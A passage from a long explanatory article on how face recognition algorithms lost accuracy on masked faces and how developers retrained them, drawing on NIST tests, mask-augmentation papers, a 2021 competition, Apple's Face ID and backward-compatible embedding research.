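| ArcFace | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| SphereFace | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| VGGFace | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

For all four systems, a second mask raised the average score of both same-person and different-person pairs. (One of the paper's figure captions describes the opposite pattern for same-person pairs, but these averages contradict it.) The researchers suggest that similar masks make strangers look more alike, and that different masks make two pictures of the same person look less alike.

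On balance, the second mask helps some systems and hurts others. Neurotechnology's equal error rate fell from 1.0% with one mask to 0.04% with two, but ArcFace's rose from 2.8% to 4.8% and SphereFace's from 15.6% to 25.5%. To exclude every impostor pair in the sample, ArcFace would have had to reject 99.8% of genuine pairs, so at least one pair of masked strangers scored higher than almost all pairs showing the same person.

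The researchers also tried drawing a mask on the unmasked reference photo before comparing it with a person in a real mask, which is more practical than taking a second reference photo of everyone. This lowered Neurotechnology's equal error rate from 1.0% to 0.3%, but ArcFace's rose slightly. Average scores between different people again went up.

A mask could become part of a person's apparent identity. Somebody suggested to NIST that people who always wear the same patterned mask would be easier to recognise. Ngan and colleagues didn't want to encourage developers to use this, because masks might become more uniform as effective mass-produced ones became common. Using the mask to identify people is also insecure, since an impostor can buy the same one.

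### Two exceptions

Two of the newer algorithms avoided the rise in false matches. Idemia's July 2020 version (idemia-006) and one that Pensees submitted that August (pensees-001) had roughly the same false match rate whether neither, one or both photographs showed a mask. Their false non-match rates also stayed about the same when NIST added a mask to the reference as well as the probe.

Ngan and colleagues sketch a design that could produce this result. The software first checks whether a photograph shows a mask. From a bare face, it extracts one set of features for the whole face and another for the periocular region, the area around the eyes. From a masked face, it extracts only the periocular features. It compares whole faces if both photographs are bare, and periocular regions otherwise. The mask's pixels never enter the comparison, so they can't cause two strangers to match. Because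 a bare reference image, such as a passport photo, provides both sets of features, it can be compared with either a masked or a bare face.

NIST offers this design only as an example, and the two companies may have done something else, but one detail in the results fits it. An algorithm that switches to the eyes whenever it detects a mask would ignore a visible nose, and so do comparatively badly with low masks, which leave the nose uncovered. Under a low mask, Idemia's newer algorithm rejected 3.3% of genuine travellers and Pensees's rejected 3.1%, compared with 0.8% for Deepglint's. Under the medium mask, the rates were 5.4%, 4.6% and 2.4%, a much smaller relative gap.

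The exceptions were therefore not the most accurate algorithms for checking a masked traveller against a passport. But Deepglint's algorithm was among those whose false match rate rose when both photographs showed masked faces, so an airport that enrols masked passengers might reasonably prefer one of the exceptions.

### Why resetting the threshold isn't enough

In the worked example, the first network needs a threshold of 0.31 or lower to match Anna in a mask to her bare photo, but it needs one above 0.69 to reject Ben when he and Anna both wear masks, so no single threshold works for both cases. An operator could add a mask detector and use a different threshold for each combination of masked and bare photographs. The conflict doesn't arise at a border gate, because the passport photo is always bare and so the two photographs are never both masked.

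But a separate threshold only works if the scores of genuine travellers and impostors remain far enough apart. *Masked Face Recognition* measures this with the Fisher discriminant ratio:

FDR = (μ_G − μ_I)² / (σ_G² + σ_I²)

Here μ_G and μ_I are the average scores of same-person and different-person pairs, and σ_G and σ_I are their standard deviations. A higher ratio means the two sets of scores overlap less. The threshold doesn't appear in the formula, so changing it cannot improve the ratio. A mask on the probe lowered the ratio from 33.5 to 9.4 for ArcFace and from 9.2 to 1.9 for SphereFace. Even with a threshold chosen for these masked pictures to allow one false match in a hundred, SphereFace rejected 58% of same-person pairs, compared with 3.6% without masks.

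Better systems leave a wider gap between same-person scores and stranger scores, so masks can lower the same-person scores further before errors rise. In the pilot study, masks cut the average same-person score of Neurotechnology's product from 110.8 to 69.5 but hardly changed its equal error rate, because scores between strangers stayed near 2. Resetting the threshold might have been enough for that product and those 24 people. In a larger test, more pairs would fall in the range where the scores overlap, and the researchers expected that errors could increase.

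### Why a second attempt may fail too

Suppose that a gate rejects 40% of masked travellers on the first attempt. If every rejection were bad luck, with the same 40% risk for everyone each time, only 16% would fail twice. If the algorithm instead always fails on the same 40% of people, all of them will fail again. In general, if traveller i has a probability p_i of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are otherwise independent, the share who fail twice is:

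average of p_i² = (average of p_i)² + variance of p_i

The risk of failure varies widely between travellers when failures depend on the person and the mask rather than the particular picture. For example, if half the travellers have a 70% risk and the other half a 10% risk, the average is still 40%, but 25% of travellers fail both of two attempts.

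## How were the systems retrained, and how much accuracy came back?

In most published repairs, developers used software to draw masks on some of their existing photographs of bare faces, then trained a network on the mixture. In a controlled comparison from 2021, this raised the share of masked people a network correctly accepted from 69% to 77%. A few companies cut their error rates on masked faces roughly tenfold during 2020, although NIST, which measured the change, didn't know how they had done it. The best algorithms at the end of that year still rejected several times as many masked travellers as bare-faced ones.

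### Drawing masks on old photographs

A network needs labelled photographs of the same people with and without masks to learn to match masked faces to bare ones. Hardly any existed in 2020. *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2020) describes a dataset of 24,771 images from Wuhan as by far the largest available, whereas training sets for face recognition often contain millions. It also lacked photographs of the same people without masks, and its faces were not aligned.

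Drawing masks on existing photographs, a technique called mask augmentation, creates masked images that don't need new labels. A picture of Anna with a mask drawn on it is still a picture of Anna. The technique works because masks are a covariate shift, meaning that they change how a face looks but not whose face it is.

Anwar and Raychowdhury released MaskTheFace, a free tool that adds masks to photographs of faces. It finds the landmarks of a face with Dlib, the toolkit NIST also used, and uses them to estimate how far the head is tilted. It then picks a picture of a mask made for a similar angle and warps it to fit six key points on the face. Users can choose among five types of mask and 24 patterns, or add their own, so the results are more varied than the plain shapes in NIST's test. The tool can also process a whole folder of photographs at once.

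*Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, which adds masks to photographs using a three-dimensional model of the face. Software estimates the shape of the face and the position of the camera from a single photograph, then unrolls the surface of the face into a flat image called a UV texture map. It blends a randomly chosen mask into this map, wraps the map back around the face and renders the result from the original camera position. The mask therefore follows the curve of the nose and cheeks and turns with the head.

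Deng and colleagues drew masks onto photographs during training ("online"), with a fixed probability for each photograph. The same photograph can then appear unmasked in one pass through the data and masked in another, and the developer doesn't need to store a second copy of the dataset.

Some researchers used image generators to fill in the hidden half of the face before comparing it. A generator can produce a plausible nose, but the masked photo doesn't show what the real one looks like. Deng and colleagues left these methods out of their competition because evaluating them online was more complicated.

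### Learning from triplets

Training needs a rule that turns mistakes into a number, called the loss, which the training process then tries to reduce. Anwar and Raychowdhury used FaceNet, a well-known system that learns from triplets of photographs. Each triplet has an anchor a, a second photograph p of the same person (the positive) and a photograph n of somebody else (the negative). The triplet loss is:

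L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

Here f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the embeddings that the network f computes for the three photographs, and ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² is the squared distance between the first two. The margin α is a positive number chosen by the developer. The loss is zero only if the squared distance from the anchor to the stranger's photograph exceeds the squared distance from the anchor to the same person's photograph by at least α. Otherwise, training adjusts the parameters to move the positive closer to the anchor and the negative further away.

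In the invented example of Anna and Ben, suppose each embedding is scaled to a length of 1, with masked Anna as the anchor, bare-faced Anna as the positive and masked Ben as the negative. In the first network, which relied heavily on the mask, the squared distance is 1.385 between Anna's two pictures and 0.615 between masked Anna and masked Ben. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 1.385 − 0.615 + 0.2 = 0.97, so training will change this network. In the second network, which relied more on the eyes, the two distances are swapped and the loss is zero. But if all the training photographs show bare faces, this triplet never occurs, and nothing in the training discourages the first network's mistake.

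### The first retraining experiment

Anwar and Raychowdhury trained two copies of the same network from scratch. They trained one on 362,502 photographs of 8,631 people from the public dataset VGGFace2, and the other on the same photographs plus copies with masks drawn on, 697,084 images in all. Each mask was chosen at random from green surgical, blue surgical, N95 and cloth. They kept the original photographs to preserve accuracy on bare faces. Each network took about 42 hours to train on a workstation with a GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card, so a small laboratory could afford the experiment.

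The second network was trained on almost twice as many images as the first. Anwar and Raychowdhury argue that the comparison was still fair enough, because the copies added no new people and no new information about bare faces.

They then tested both networks on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of photographs from the internet, with every combination of bare faces and four kinds of drawn mask. They measured the true positive rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that a system accepts (100% minus the FNMR). The network without mask training accepted about 86% of same-person pairs when both faces were bare, but only about 30% in the worst combination with masks. The network with mask training did almost equally well on every combination, and its true positive rate was on average about 38 percentage points higher than the other network's.

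Some of that gain may come from the difference in thresholds. FaceNet accepts two faces as a match when the distance between them is below a threshold, so a higher threshold is more lenient. The researchers set the first network's threshold at 1.67 using bare faces and kept it for masked faces, as an operator unprepared for masks would have done. They set the second network's threshold at 2.01 using masked faces. The comparison shows what an operator would gain by installing the new network with a new threshold, but not how much retraining alone contributed.

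The definition of false acceptance is also unclear. The text gives the usual one, in which the rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, with a limit of 0.1%. The printed formula instead divides the false acceptances by all acceptances, true and false:

FP / (TP + FP) = 0.001

FP is the number of false positives (strangers accepted) and TP the number of true positives (genuine pairs accepted). The printed formula gives the share of acceptances that are wrong, which depends on how many genuine pairs the system accepts. In a test with 3,000 genuine pairs and 3,000 pairs of strangers, the usual definition allows three false acceptances. The printed formula allows two if the system accepts 86% of genuine pairs, and none if it accepts 30%, because one false acceptance among 901 acceptances would exceed the limit. But the researchers set each threshold on pictures that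 suited the network, so even if they used the printed formula, it probably made little difference.

### A small test with real masks

To test whether a network trained on drawn masks could also handle real ones, Anwar and Raychowdhury collected MFR2, a set of 269 photographs of 53 celebrities and politicians from the internet, some masked and some not. It included cloth masks in colours and textures that were not in the network's training data. On MFR2, the mask-trained network's true positive rate was about 34 points higher than the other network's, and its results were only two to four points worse than with drawn masks.

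That gain is too large to be an accident of 424 same-person pairs. The false acceptance rate is another matter. With only 424 different-person pairs, a single mistake amounts to 0.24%, so the test can't show whether the system would meet a limit of one in 1,000, let alone the one in 100,000 that NIST used. Anwar and Raychowdhury relaxed the limit to about 0.2%, which they calculated by allowing two wrong predictions among all the pairs. (They give the number of pairs as 848 in one place and 894 in another.)

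They also recalculated the threshold on the real masks, choosing it on one part of the test set and measuring the result on another. An airport that trained its network only on drawn masks would need labelled photographs of real masked travellers to do the same. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn from drawn masks to recognise people in real ones, but weaker evidence that an operator could install it without further calibration.

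### ArcFace and a more controlled comparison

By 2021, many face recognition networks learned with a different loss, called ArcFace. During training, the network has one reference direction, or centre, for each person in the training set, and it has to assign every photograph to the right one. The loss is:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ e^(s·cos(θ_yᵢ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ_yᵢ + m)) + Σ_(j≠yᵢ) e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

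N is the number of photographs in a batch, i is one of them, and yᵢ is the person it shows. θ_yᵢ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the right person's centre, while θⱼ is the angle to the centre of another person j. The scale s controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between angles. The formula adds the margin m to θ_yᵢ, so the loss is calculated as if the photograph were further from the right person's centre than it is. The fraction in square brackets works like a probability that the network picks the right person, and the loss is small when the fraction is close to 1.

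Deng and colleagues used s = 64 and m = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Suppose there are only two people, and an embedding lies 60 degrees from the correct person's centre and 70 degrees from the other person's. Without a margin, the loss would be about 0.00004, and training would barely move the embedding. Adding the margin raises the 60-degree angle to almost 89 degrees in the loss calculation, and the loss rises to about 20. Training will therefore keep moving the embedding until it is much closer to its own centre than to the other.

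Mask augmentation needs no change to this formula. A photograph of Anna with a mask drawn on it has the same label as her unmasked photographs, so the loss pulls the embeddings of both towards the same centre. After training, the developer discards the centres and keeps the part of the network that computes embeddings.

Deng and colleagues trained baseline networks this way for a competition at a computer vision conference. They used two existing datasets: MS1M, with 5.1 million photographs of 93,000 people, and Glint360K, with 17 million photographs of 360,000 people. For one network on each dataset, they drew masks on 10% of the training images and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

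To test with real masks, Deng and colleagues collected one masked and two unmasked photographs of each of 6,964 people, none of whom appeared in the training data. This gave 13,928 same-person pairs and about 97 million different-person pairs, far more than in MFR2. The table shows the true positive rates they report. R18, their smallest network, has 18 layers, and R100, their largest, has 100.

| Training data | Network | Training images with masks | Masked test | Bare-face test |
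|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS1M | R18 | None | 47.9% | 68.3% |
| MS1M | R100 | None | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| MS1M | R100 | 10% | 77.3% | 83.8% |
| Glint360K | R18 | None | 53.3% | 72.1% |
| Glint360K | R100 | None | 75.6% | 90.7% |
| Glint360K | R100 | 10% | 83.7% | 90.0% |

The last two columns can't be compared with each other because the tests used different people and different limits on false matches, one in 10,000 for masked faces and one in a million for bare faces. Comparisons within each column are fair.

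Training on faces with drawn-on masks raised the true positive rate on masked faces by about eight percentage points with either dataset. This eliminated 27% of the false rejections for the network trained on MS1M and 33% for the one trained on Glint360K, so most of the errors on masked faces remained. On bare faces, the true positive rate fell by 0.5 points with MS1M and 0.6 with Glint360K.

A larger network helped more, even without masks in training. Going from R18, the smallest network, to R100, the largest, on MS1M raised the result on masked faces by 21 points, from 47.9% to 69.1%. It also raised the result on bare faces by 16 points, so the larger network was better at recognising people in general, and this carried over to masked faces. But a developer already using the 50-layer version would have gained only about five points by switching to R100, less than the gain from drawn masks.

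A larger network also takes longer to run. R100 takes about 7.0 milliseconds per image on the graphics processor used in the competition, compared with 1.9 for R18, and its file is almost three times as large. Adding masks to the training data does not change the network's speed or size.

Training on more photographs of bare faces also helped. Replacing MS1M with Glint360K raised R100's masked result of 69.1 by 6.5 points, and adding drawn masks raised it by 8.2. The network trained with both changes scored 83.7, almost exactly the 83.8 expected from adding the two gains. This suggests that the network learned something from the masks that it did not learn from 12 million more images.

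By mid-August 2021, the best competition entries had beaten the baselines on both masked and bare faces. The best entry trained on MS1M reached 84.2% on masked faces and 90.5% on bare faces, and the best trained on Glint360K reached 89.0% and 93.5%. Entrants had to use the same training photographs but could change the network and the training method, so these results don't show which change helped.

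### Copying the embedding of a bare face

A label identifies the person in a masked photograph but doesn't specify the exact embedding the network should produce. Huber, Boutros and colleagues (2021) added this information in *Mask-invariant Face Recognition through Template-level Knowledge Distillation*, with a method called MaskInv. The method uses knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). "Template-level" means that the student imitates the teacher's embeddings instead of its predictions of identity.

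The teacher is an existing network that works well on bare faces, and its parameters stay fixed. At each step, both networks receive the same photographs, but software draws a mask on the student's copy with 50% probability. For example, the teacher might compute an embedding from Anna's bare face while the student computes one from her masked face. Training then adjusts the student to make its embedding more like the teacher's.

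The student has two goals at once:

L_total = L_identity + λ · L_KD

L_identity is a variant of the ArcFace loss in which the margin varies randomly around 0.5. L_KD is the distillation loss, and the weight λ determines how much it counts. For a single photograph, the distillation loss is the mean squared difference between the two embeddings:

L_KD = (1/D) Σⱼ (Sⱼ − Tⱼ)²

D is the number of values in an embedding, and Sⱼ and Tⱼ are the student's and the teacher's values at position j. (The paper's formula subtracts this quantity from 1, which must be a misprint, because minimising the result would push the embeddings apart and the text describes the loss as the mean squared error.) Because the differences are small, Huber and colleagues set λ to 100. In one version of MaskInv, they raised it to 3,000 for roughly the last quarter of training. The distillation loss then dropped sharply, while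 the identity loss hardly changed.

They also trained a version with λ set to zero, which used the same drawn masks but no teacher, so it shows how much the distillation adds. On photographs of 47 people in real masks, with false matches limited to one in 1,000, the teacher rejected 8.1% of genuine pairs. The version trained on drawn masks alone rejected 5.8%, and so did the version with the stronger distillation. Before rounding, the version without distillation did slightly better, but the difference is not meaningful with so few people.

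Distillation did better on other measures. It increased the Fisher discriminant ratio from 10.9 to 11.3, so genuine and impostor scores overlapped slightly less. When one photograph was masked and the other bare, it beat augmentation alone on four of five larger benchmarks with drawn masks, by 0.15 to about one percentage point. The largest gain came on a benchmark that compares frontal with profile views. Most of the improvement on real masks therefore seems to have come from augmentation, and copying the teacher helped a little in some harder cases.

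Some errors may also have been impossible for either method to fix. When Huber and colleagues compared six networks on the 47 people, allowing one false match in a hundred, every network rejected between 5.6% and 6.0% of genuine pairs. Three of the six had no mask training. All six probably failed on the same difficult photographs, perhaps because the software had found or aligned the face badly.

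Huber and colleagues also tested their networks on MFR2, the celebrity photographs. Anwar and Raychowdhury's mask-trained network had accepted 82.8% of genuine pairs there. Without any mask training, the teacher accepted 83.3%, and two other networks accepted 85.6% and 88.9%. These three had learned from 5.8 million photographs, many times as many as Anwar and Raychowdhury used. Here too, a stronger general network could make up for a lack of masks in training. But adding masks through augmentation alone still raised the teacher's acceptance rate from 83.3% to 92.5%.

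### NIST tests the next generation

These experiments don't show what companies did with their products. In November 2020, Ngan and colleagues reported on 65 algorithms that developers had submitted to NIST since mid-March. The team tested them with the same photographs, drawn masks and limit on false matches as in July. This time the developers knew that NIST would test their software on masked faces.

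A medium mask multiplied the median algorithm's FNMR by 27.7 in the older group and by 20.6 in the newer group, an improvement of about 25%. A typical new algorithm still wrongly rejected masked travellers about 20 times as often as bare-faced ones. The two groups contain different companies, so part of the change may reflect who submitted software.

Comparing two versions from the same developer avoids that problem. The table gives the FNMR that Ngan and colleagues measured for eight developers, using the medium, wide, light-blue mask.

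| Developer | Earlier version, bare | Earlier version, masked | Later version, bare | Later version, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.1% | 64.7% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Fujitsu | 1.8% | 50.5% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Tevian | 0.6% | 50.4% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| iQIYI | 1.3% | 28.7% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Xforward AI | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| VisionLabs | 0.3% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 17.7% |
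| Momentum Digital | 0.7% | 26.9% | 1.8% | 57.7% |

Idemia, Fujitsu and Tevian reduced their errors on masked faces by a factor of about 9 to 12. Their errors on bare faces fell by much less, so general progress alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, and these companies probably did something specific about masks. Neurotechnology's error rate fell by about half on both masked and bare faces, which doesn't suggest any mask-specific work. Momentum Digital's later version was worse on both.

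It isn't certain that any of the improved products used drawn masks. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, the news release about the second study, says that submissions don't indicate whether an algorithm is designed to handle masks or whether a company sells it. Developers could also have used real photographs of masked faces, a larger network, or a separate method for the area around the eyes. NIST's results measure how far the products improved, and the academic experiments show that drawn masks can cause such an improvement, but neither shows how much of the commercial gain came from drawn masks.

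### The best results barely moved

Progress was much slower at the top. Two algorithms from before the pandemic, Deepglint's and Paravision's, still had the lowest error rates with both medium and high masks. Under the high mask, the best newcomer, from Xforward AI, rejected 5.4% of genuine travellers, compared with just under 5% for those two. More companies had come close to the leaders than in July.

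With the medium mask, seven of the ten best algorithms were new, so a buyer in late 2020 had many more good products available than a year earlier. But an airport still had to choose carefully. Ngan and colleagues found that some new algorithms with error rates below 1% on bare faces rejected 10% to 40% of people in masks.

The team reported that, in the best cases, error rates rose from 0.3–0.5% without masks to 2.4–5% with them. That range covers different algorithms and masks of different heights. NIST's news release compares these results with the technology's performance on unmasked faces in 2017.

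Higher masks still caused more errors. For the median new algorithm, the false non-match rate rose by a factor of about 6 with a low mask, 20 with a medium one and 30 with a high one. All three factors were smaller than in July, and the relative improvement was largest for the low mask.

### What changed after 2020

Less detailed evidence from real cameras also pointed to improvement. At the US Department of Homeland Security's 2020 rally, the median system failed to take a picture of 14% of masked volunteers and 6% of bare-faced ones, according to Defense Daily. A better matching network can't fix these failures because it has no photograph to match. The department's Arun Vemury said that the median camera figures had improved in 2021 and that matching seemed to be improving too.

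NIST had planned a third mask report for early 2021, on searching a gallery of many people. Its web page *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, updated in March 2025, still presents the November 2020 study as its mask report and lists no third one. But NIST kept testing new algorithms, and companies published their own accounts of the results.

Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* reports results as of December 2023, when NIST had received 263 submissions. The most accurate algorithm rejected 0.60% of genuine travellers with masks, and the lowest error rate without masks was 0.13%. Neurotechnology reports its own error rates as 0.75% with masks and 0.21% without. In the summer of 2020, its algorithm had rejected 17.7% of people in the medium mask.

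These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2020. Neurotechnology describes five kinds of drawn mask without giving a result for each, and it reports results at a limit of one false match in a million, compared with one in 100,000 in the earlier study. A stricter limit should make the test harder, so the improvement may be larger than it looks, unless the masks were easier. The figures are also almost three years old and come from a company that had reason to be pleased with its ranking.

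In 2020, the best algorithms had error rates of 2.4% with a medium mask and nearly 5% with a high one. If the figures are roughly right, an error rate of 0.6% suggests that most of those errors came from the software too, rather than from a lack of information in the visible part of the face. Even in 2023, though, the best error rate with masks was more than four times the best without them.

### Face ID on the iPhone

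Apple's Face ID, which unlocks iPhones with an infrared scan of the owner's face, brought the change to ordinary users. Apple first worked around the problem. In May 2020, the iOS 13.5 update made the phone offer the passcode screen sooner when it detected a mask. In April 2021, iOS 14.5 let people in masks unlock the phone if they were also wearing an unlocked Apple Watch.

In March 2022, iOS 15.4 allowed Face ID on the iPhone 12 and later models to recognise masked owners without an Apple Watch. Owners who wanted this option had to scan their faces again. Apple said it worked by recognising the unique features around the eyes, but that Face ID was most accurate when set up for the full face only.

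Phone owners could make the new scan without a mask, which avoids the extra false matches NIST found when both photographs showed a mask. A phone maker can ask every owner for a new scan that takes a few seconds, but a border authority has to use the photographs already in people's passports.

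## What did retraining cost, and what did it leave unrepaired?

A network trained on masked faces usually gets slightly worse at recognising bare ones, and the loss can grow quickly as the share of masked training photographs rises. Large-scale retraining also takes days on dozens of expensive processors, and it can make an operator's stored embeddings useless. Much of the original problem remained. The system that won a 2021 competition on masked faces still failed to match about a quarter of same-person pairs in which one photograph showed a mask, compared with 1.5% of pairs without masks.

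### How many masks to draw

A developer who draws masks on existing photographs has to decide how many to cover. Each masked picture helps train the network on the eyes and forehead, but if it replaces the original, the network has one fewer picture of that person's nose and mouth to learn from.

The competition was the second track of the 2021 challenge for which Deng and colleagues had trained their baselines. Entrants could train on 42 million photographs of 2 million people. The hidden test set included 3,211 photographs of 862 celebrities in real masks. The organisers compared these with bare-faced pictures, allowing at most one false match in 100,000.

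At first, the organisers ranked entries by their errors on masked faces alone. Qi, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Balanced Masked and Standard Face Recognition*, describe what happened next from an entrant's point of view. People filled their training data with masked faces, and their networks got worse at bare ones. In July 2021, the organisers announced a new score in *Notice of New MFR Metrics & Leaderboard Update* (2021):

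score = 0.25 × FNMR with masks + 0.75 × FNMR without masks

The winning system came from the Chinese company SenseTime. *Towards Large-scale Masked Face Recognition* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports results for networks trained with masks drawn on 10%, 15% and 20% of the photographs. It calls 15% the best choice, but its table is easy to misread. The column headed "All-Masked" seems to give the error on masked faces, which would be only 8.7%, 8.6% and 9.3%. On that reading, the competition's formula would favour 10%, and drawing more masks would eventually make the network worse at masked faces.

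The column almost certainly contains the combined score already. The organisers couldn't change the headings on their website, so they put the new scores under the old ones. Qi and colleagues give their own "All-Masked" result as 0.1056, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in the official report on the track, list the same number as the combined score. One can therefore recover the masked error by rearranging the formula:

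FNMR with masks = 4 × score − 3 × FNMR without masks

The table applies this to the published figures, including those for a last round of fine-tuning on SenseTime's final system.

| SenseTime network | Published score | FNMR without masks | FNMR with masks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks on 10% of photographs | 0.0872 | 1.63% | 30.0% |
| Masks on 15% | 0.0860 | 1.83% | 28.9% |
| Masks on 20% | 0.0931 | 3.11% | 27.9% |
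| Final system before fine-tuning | 0.0764 | 1.45% | 26.2% |
| Final system after fine-tuning | 0.0757 | 1.48% | 25.8% |

Each increase in the share of masked training faces reduced the error on masked faces by about one percentage point. The first increase added only 0.2 points to the error on bare faces, but the second added 1.3. Since the competition's score gives bare faces three times as much weight as masked ones, 15% was the right choice for the competition.

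The best ratio depends on how common masks are at the camera. If every false rejection is equally bad, on these figures 20% is best when more than about 56% of people wear masks, and 10% is best when fewer than about 16% do. The 20% network would have suited an airport in the summer of 2020, and the 10% network a few years later. These break-even points are rough, because Zhang and colleagues give only one result per ratio and some of the differences may be due to chance.

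They fine-tuned the final system for three more passes through the data, with masks on 33% of the photographs. The masked error fell by about 0.4 points and the bare-face error rose by 0.03, so this step was also worthwhile under the competition's rule. It's a little surprising that masking 33% of the photographs did so little harm, since masking 20% had done much more. Perhaps three passes were too few for a well-trained network to lose much of what it had learned about whole faces.

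The runner-up, Kakao Enterprise, did better than SenseTime on masked faces. By the same calculation, Kakao's error was 23.5% with masks and 2.4% without, so it would have beaten SenseTime under the original rule.

### How much of the loss was avoidable?

Qi and colleagues drew masks on no more than 10% of their training photographs. They say they chose this limit after some experiments, but don't publish results for other ratios. Their system rejected 1.9% of genuine pairs without masks and, by the same calculation, 36.6% with them. SenseTime's system did better on both, so the mask ratio can't explain the difference. The two teams used different networks, and SenseTime had far more computing power.

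The first-phase leaderboard published by Zhu and colleagues also suggests that a large loss of accuracy on bare faces was avoidable. Two entries had almost the same calculated error on masked faces (35.2% and 35.8%), but one rejected 5.9% of genuine pairs without masks and the other only 1.6%.

Huber and colleagues report only a minor loss on bare faces for MaskInv, their student-and-teacher method, even with masks on half of the student's photographs. Across five standard tests without masks, accuracy stayed the same on the easiest and fell by 0.07 to 0.52 percentage points on three others. On the fifth, which compares frontal with profile views, accuracy fell from 98.67% to 97.57%, so the share of wrong decisions nearly doubled, from 1.3% to 2.4%.

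The version trained on drawn masks without a teacher lost about as much on the profile test, so the drawn masks seem to have caused the loss. A profile view already hides half the face, and a network that has learned to rely less on the nose and mouth may have too few visible features left to identify the person. This is only a guess, because the test doesn't show which features the network used.

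MaskInv's losses look smaller than SenseTime's partly because its tests are more lenient. They measure accuracy, the share of all pairs that a system gets right, without requiring the system to keep false matches below one in 100,000.

### Days of computing

A full training run on the 42 million photographs took SenseTime 10 days on 32 Nvidia A100 processors. Storing many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduced this to six days. Also comparing each photograph with only a random sample of the other people in the dataset reduced it further to four days, but raised the calculated error on masked faces from 26.2% to 26.9%.

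Much of the difficulty comes from the loss function, which requires a centre for each of the 2 million people during training. Each centre has 512 numbers, so together they add about a billion numbers to those in the network itself. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this part of the training would take 12.4 gigabytes of memory on every processor if each held all the centres, but only 1.3 gigabytes when they divided the centres among 32 processors.

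Using more processors shortens training but doesn't reduce the total processor time. *WebFace260M* (2022), the paper that describes the dataset, reports that training a 100-layer network took 233 hours on 8 processors (1,864 processor-hours) and 9 hours on 256 (2,304 processor-hours). SenseTime's six-day run took about 4,600 processor-hours.

The best mask ratio is hard to predict, and testing three ratios at full scale requires three full training runs. Fine-tuning takes much less computation. SenseTime's last step took three passes through the data, compared with 17 for a complete training run.

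### Why old and new embeddings don't match

Retraining also affects operators who store embeddings. The loss function rewards a network for the angles between embeddings and doesn't care in which direction they point. If one rotates all of them together, every similarity score stays the same:

cos(Ra, Rb) = cos(a, b)

Here a and b are two embeddings and R is any rotation. Suppose an old network places Anna at (1, 0) and Ben at (0, 1), while a new one places Anna at (0, 1) and Ben at (−1, 0). Both networks separate the two perfectly, but an operator who compares Anna's new embedding with the old gallery will match her perfectly to Ben. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a new embedding will usually match nobody in the old gallery.

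*Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared embeddings from an old network, trained on half of the people in a dataset, with embeddings from a newer one trained on all of them. The system accepted 0.0% of genuine pairs.

The obvious solution is to run the new network on every stored photograph, which engineers call backfilling. The 100-layer network in the other track of the 2021 challenge took 7 milliseconds per image. At that speed, one processor would take about two hours to process a million photographs and 81 days to process a billion. A border gate doesn't need backfilling, because it can run the new network on the passport photo too. If an operator kept the embeddings but deleted the photographs, everyone has to enrol again, as iPhone owners did when they scanned their faces a second time for Apple's mask option.

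Shen and colleagues looked for a way to train the new network so that it could use the old gallery. One might expect that it would be enough to penalise the distance between the new and old embeddings of each photograph, much as MaskInv does with its student and teacher. In their experiment, this raised the acceptance rate only from 0.0% to 3.1%. They had more success with backward-compatible training, which adds a second term to the loss:

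L_BCT = L(new centres, new network) + λ · L(old centres, new network)

Both terms measure how well the new network's embeddings identify the people in the training photographs. The first uses centres that the network learns as usual. The second uses fixed centres from the old network's training, and λ sets this term's weight. An embedding of Anna therefore has to be close to both her old centre and her new one. This works only if the developer has kept the old centres, which are no longer needed for recognising faces.

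The table shows how many genuine matches each combination found. The limit on false matches was one in 10,000 comparisons for verification and one in 100 searches of the gallery.

| Embeddings compared | Verification | Gallery search |
|---|---|---|
| Old with old | 77.9% | 59.3% |
| New with old, ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New with old, backward-compatible training | 80.3% | 67.2% |
| New with new, backward-compatible training | 85.4% | 73.9% |
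| New with new, ordinary training | 87.0% | 76.9% |

An operator who installed the compatible network without updating the gallery would gain 2.4 points in verification, about a quarter of the 9.1 points available from an ordinary new network and a complete backfill. Even after a complete backfill, the compatible network would be 1.6 points worse in verification and 3.0 points worse in search than one trained without the extra term. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) also criticizes this family of methods for losing performance by tying a good new network to the flawed embeddings of an old one.

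The method doesn't always work, either. When the old network had been trained with a very different loss, comparing new embeddings with old ones gave worse results (67.1%) than keeping the old system (73.3%). None of these experiments involved masks, so it's unclear how well a mask-trained network could place masked faces near the old embeddings of unmasked ones.

Later work tries to put the repaired network to use before backfilling is finished. Normally, the operator keeps using the old network until the whole gallery has been recomputed. *FastFill* (2023) uses a compatible network from the start and replaces the stored embeddings gradually, starting with those it estimates to be most uncertain. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) starts with the embeddings furthest from the average for their class (in face recognition, the person), on the grounds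 that these represent the class least well. The order matters most when the operator can recompute only a small part of the gallery, such as 10%.

### Other masks, sunglasses and scarves

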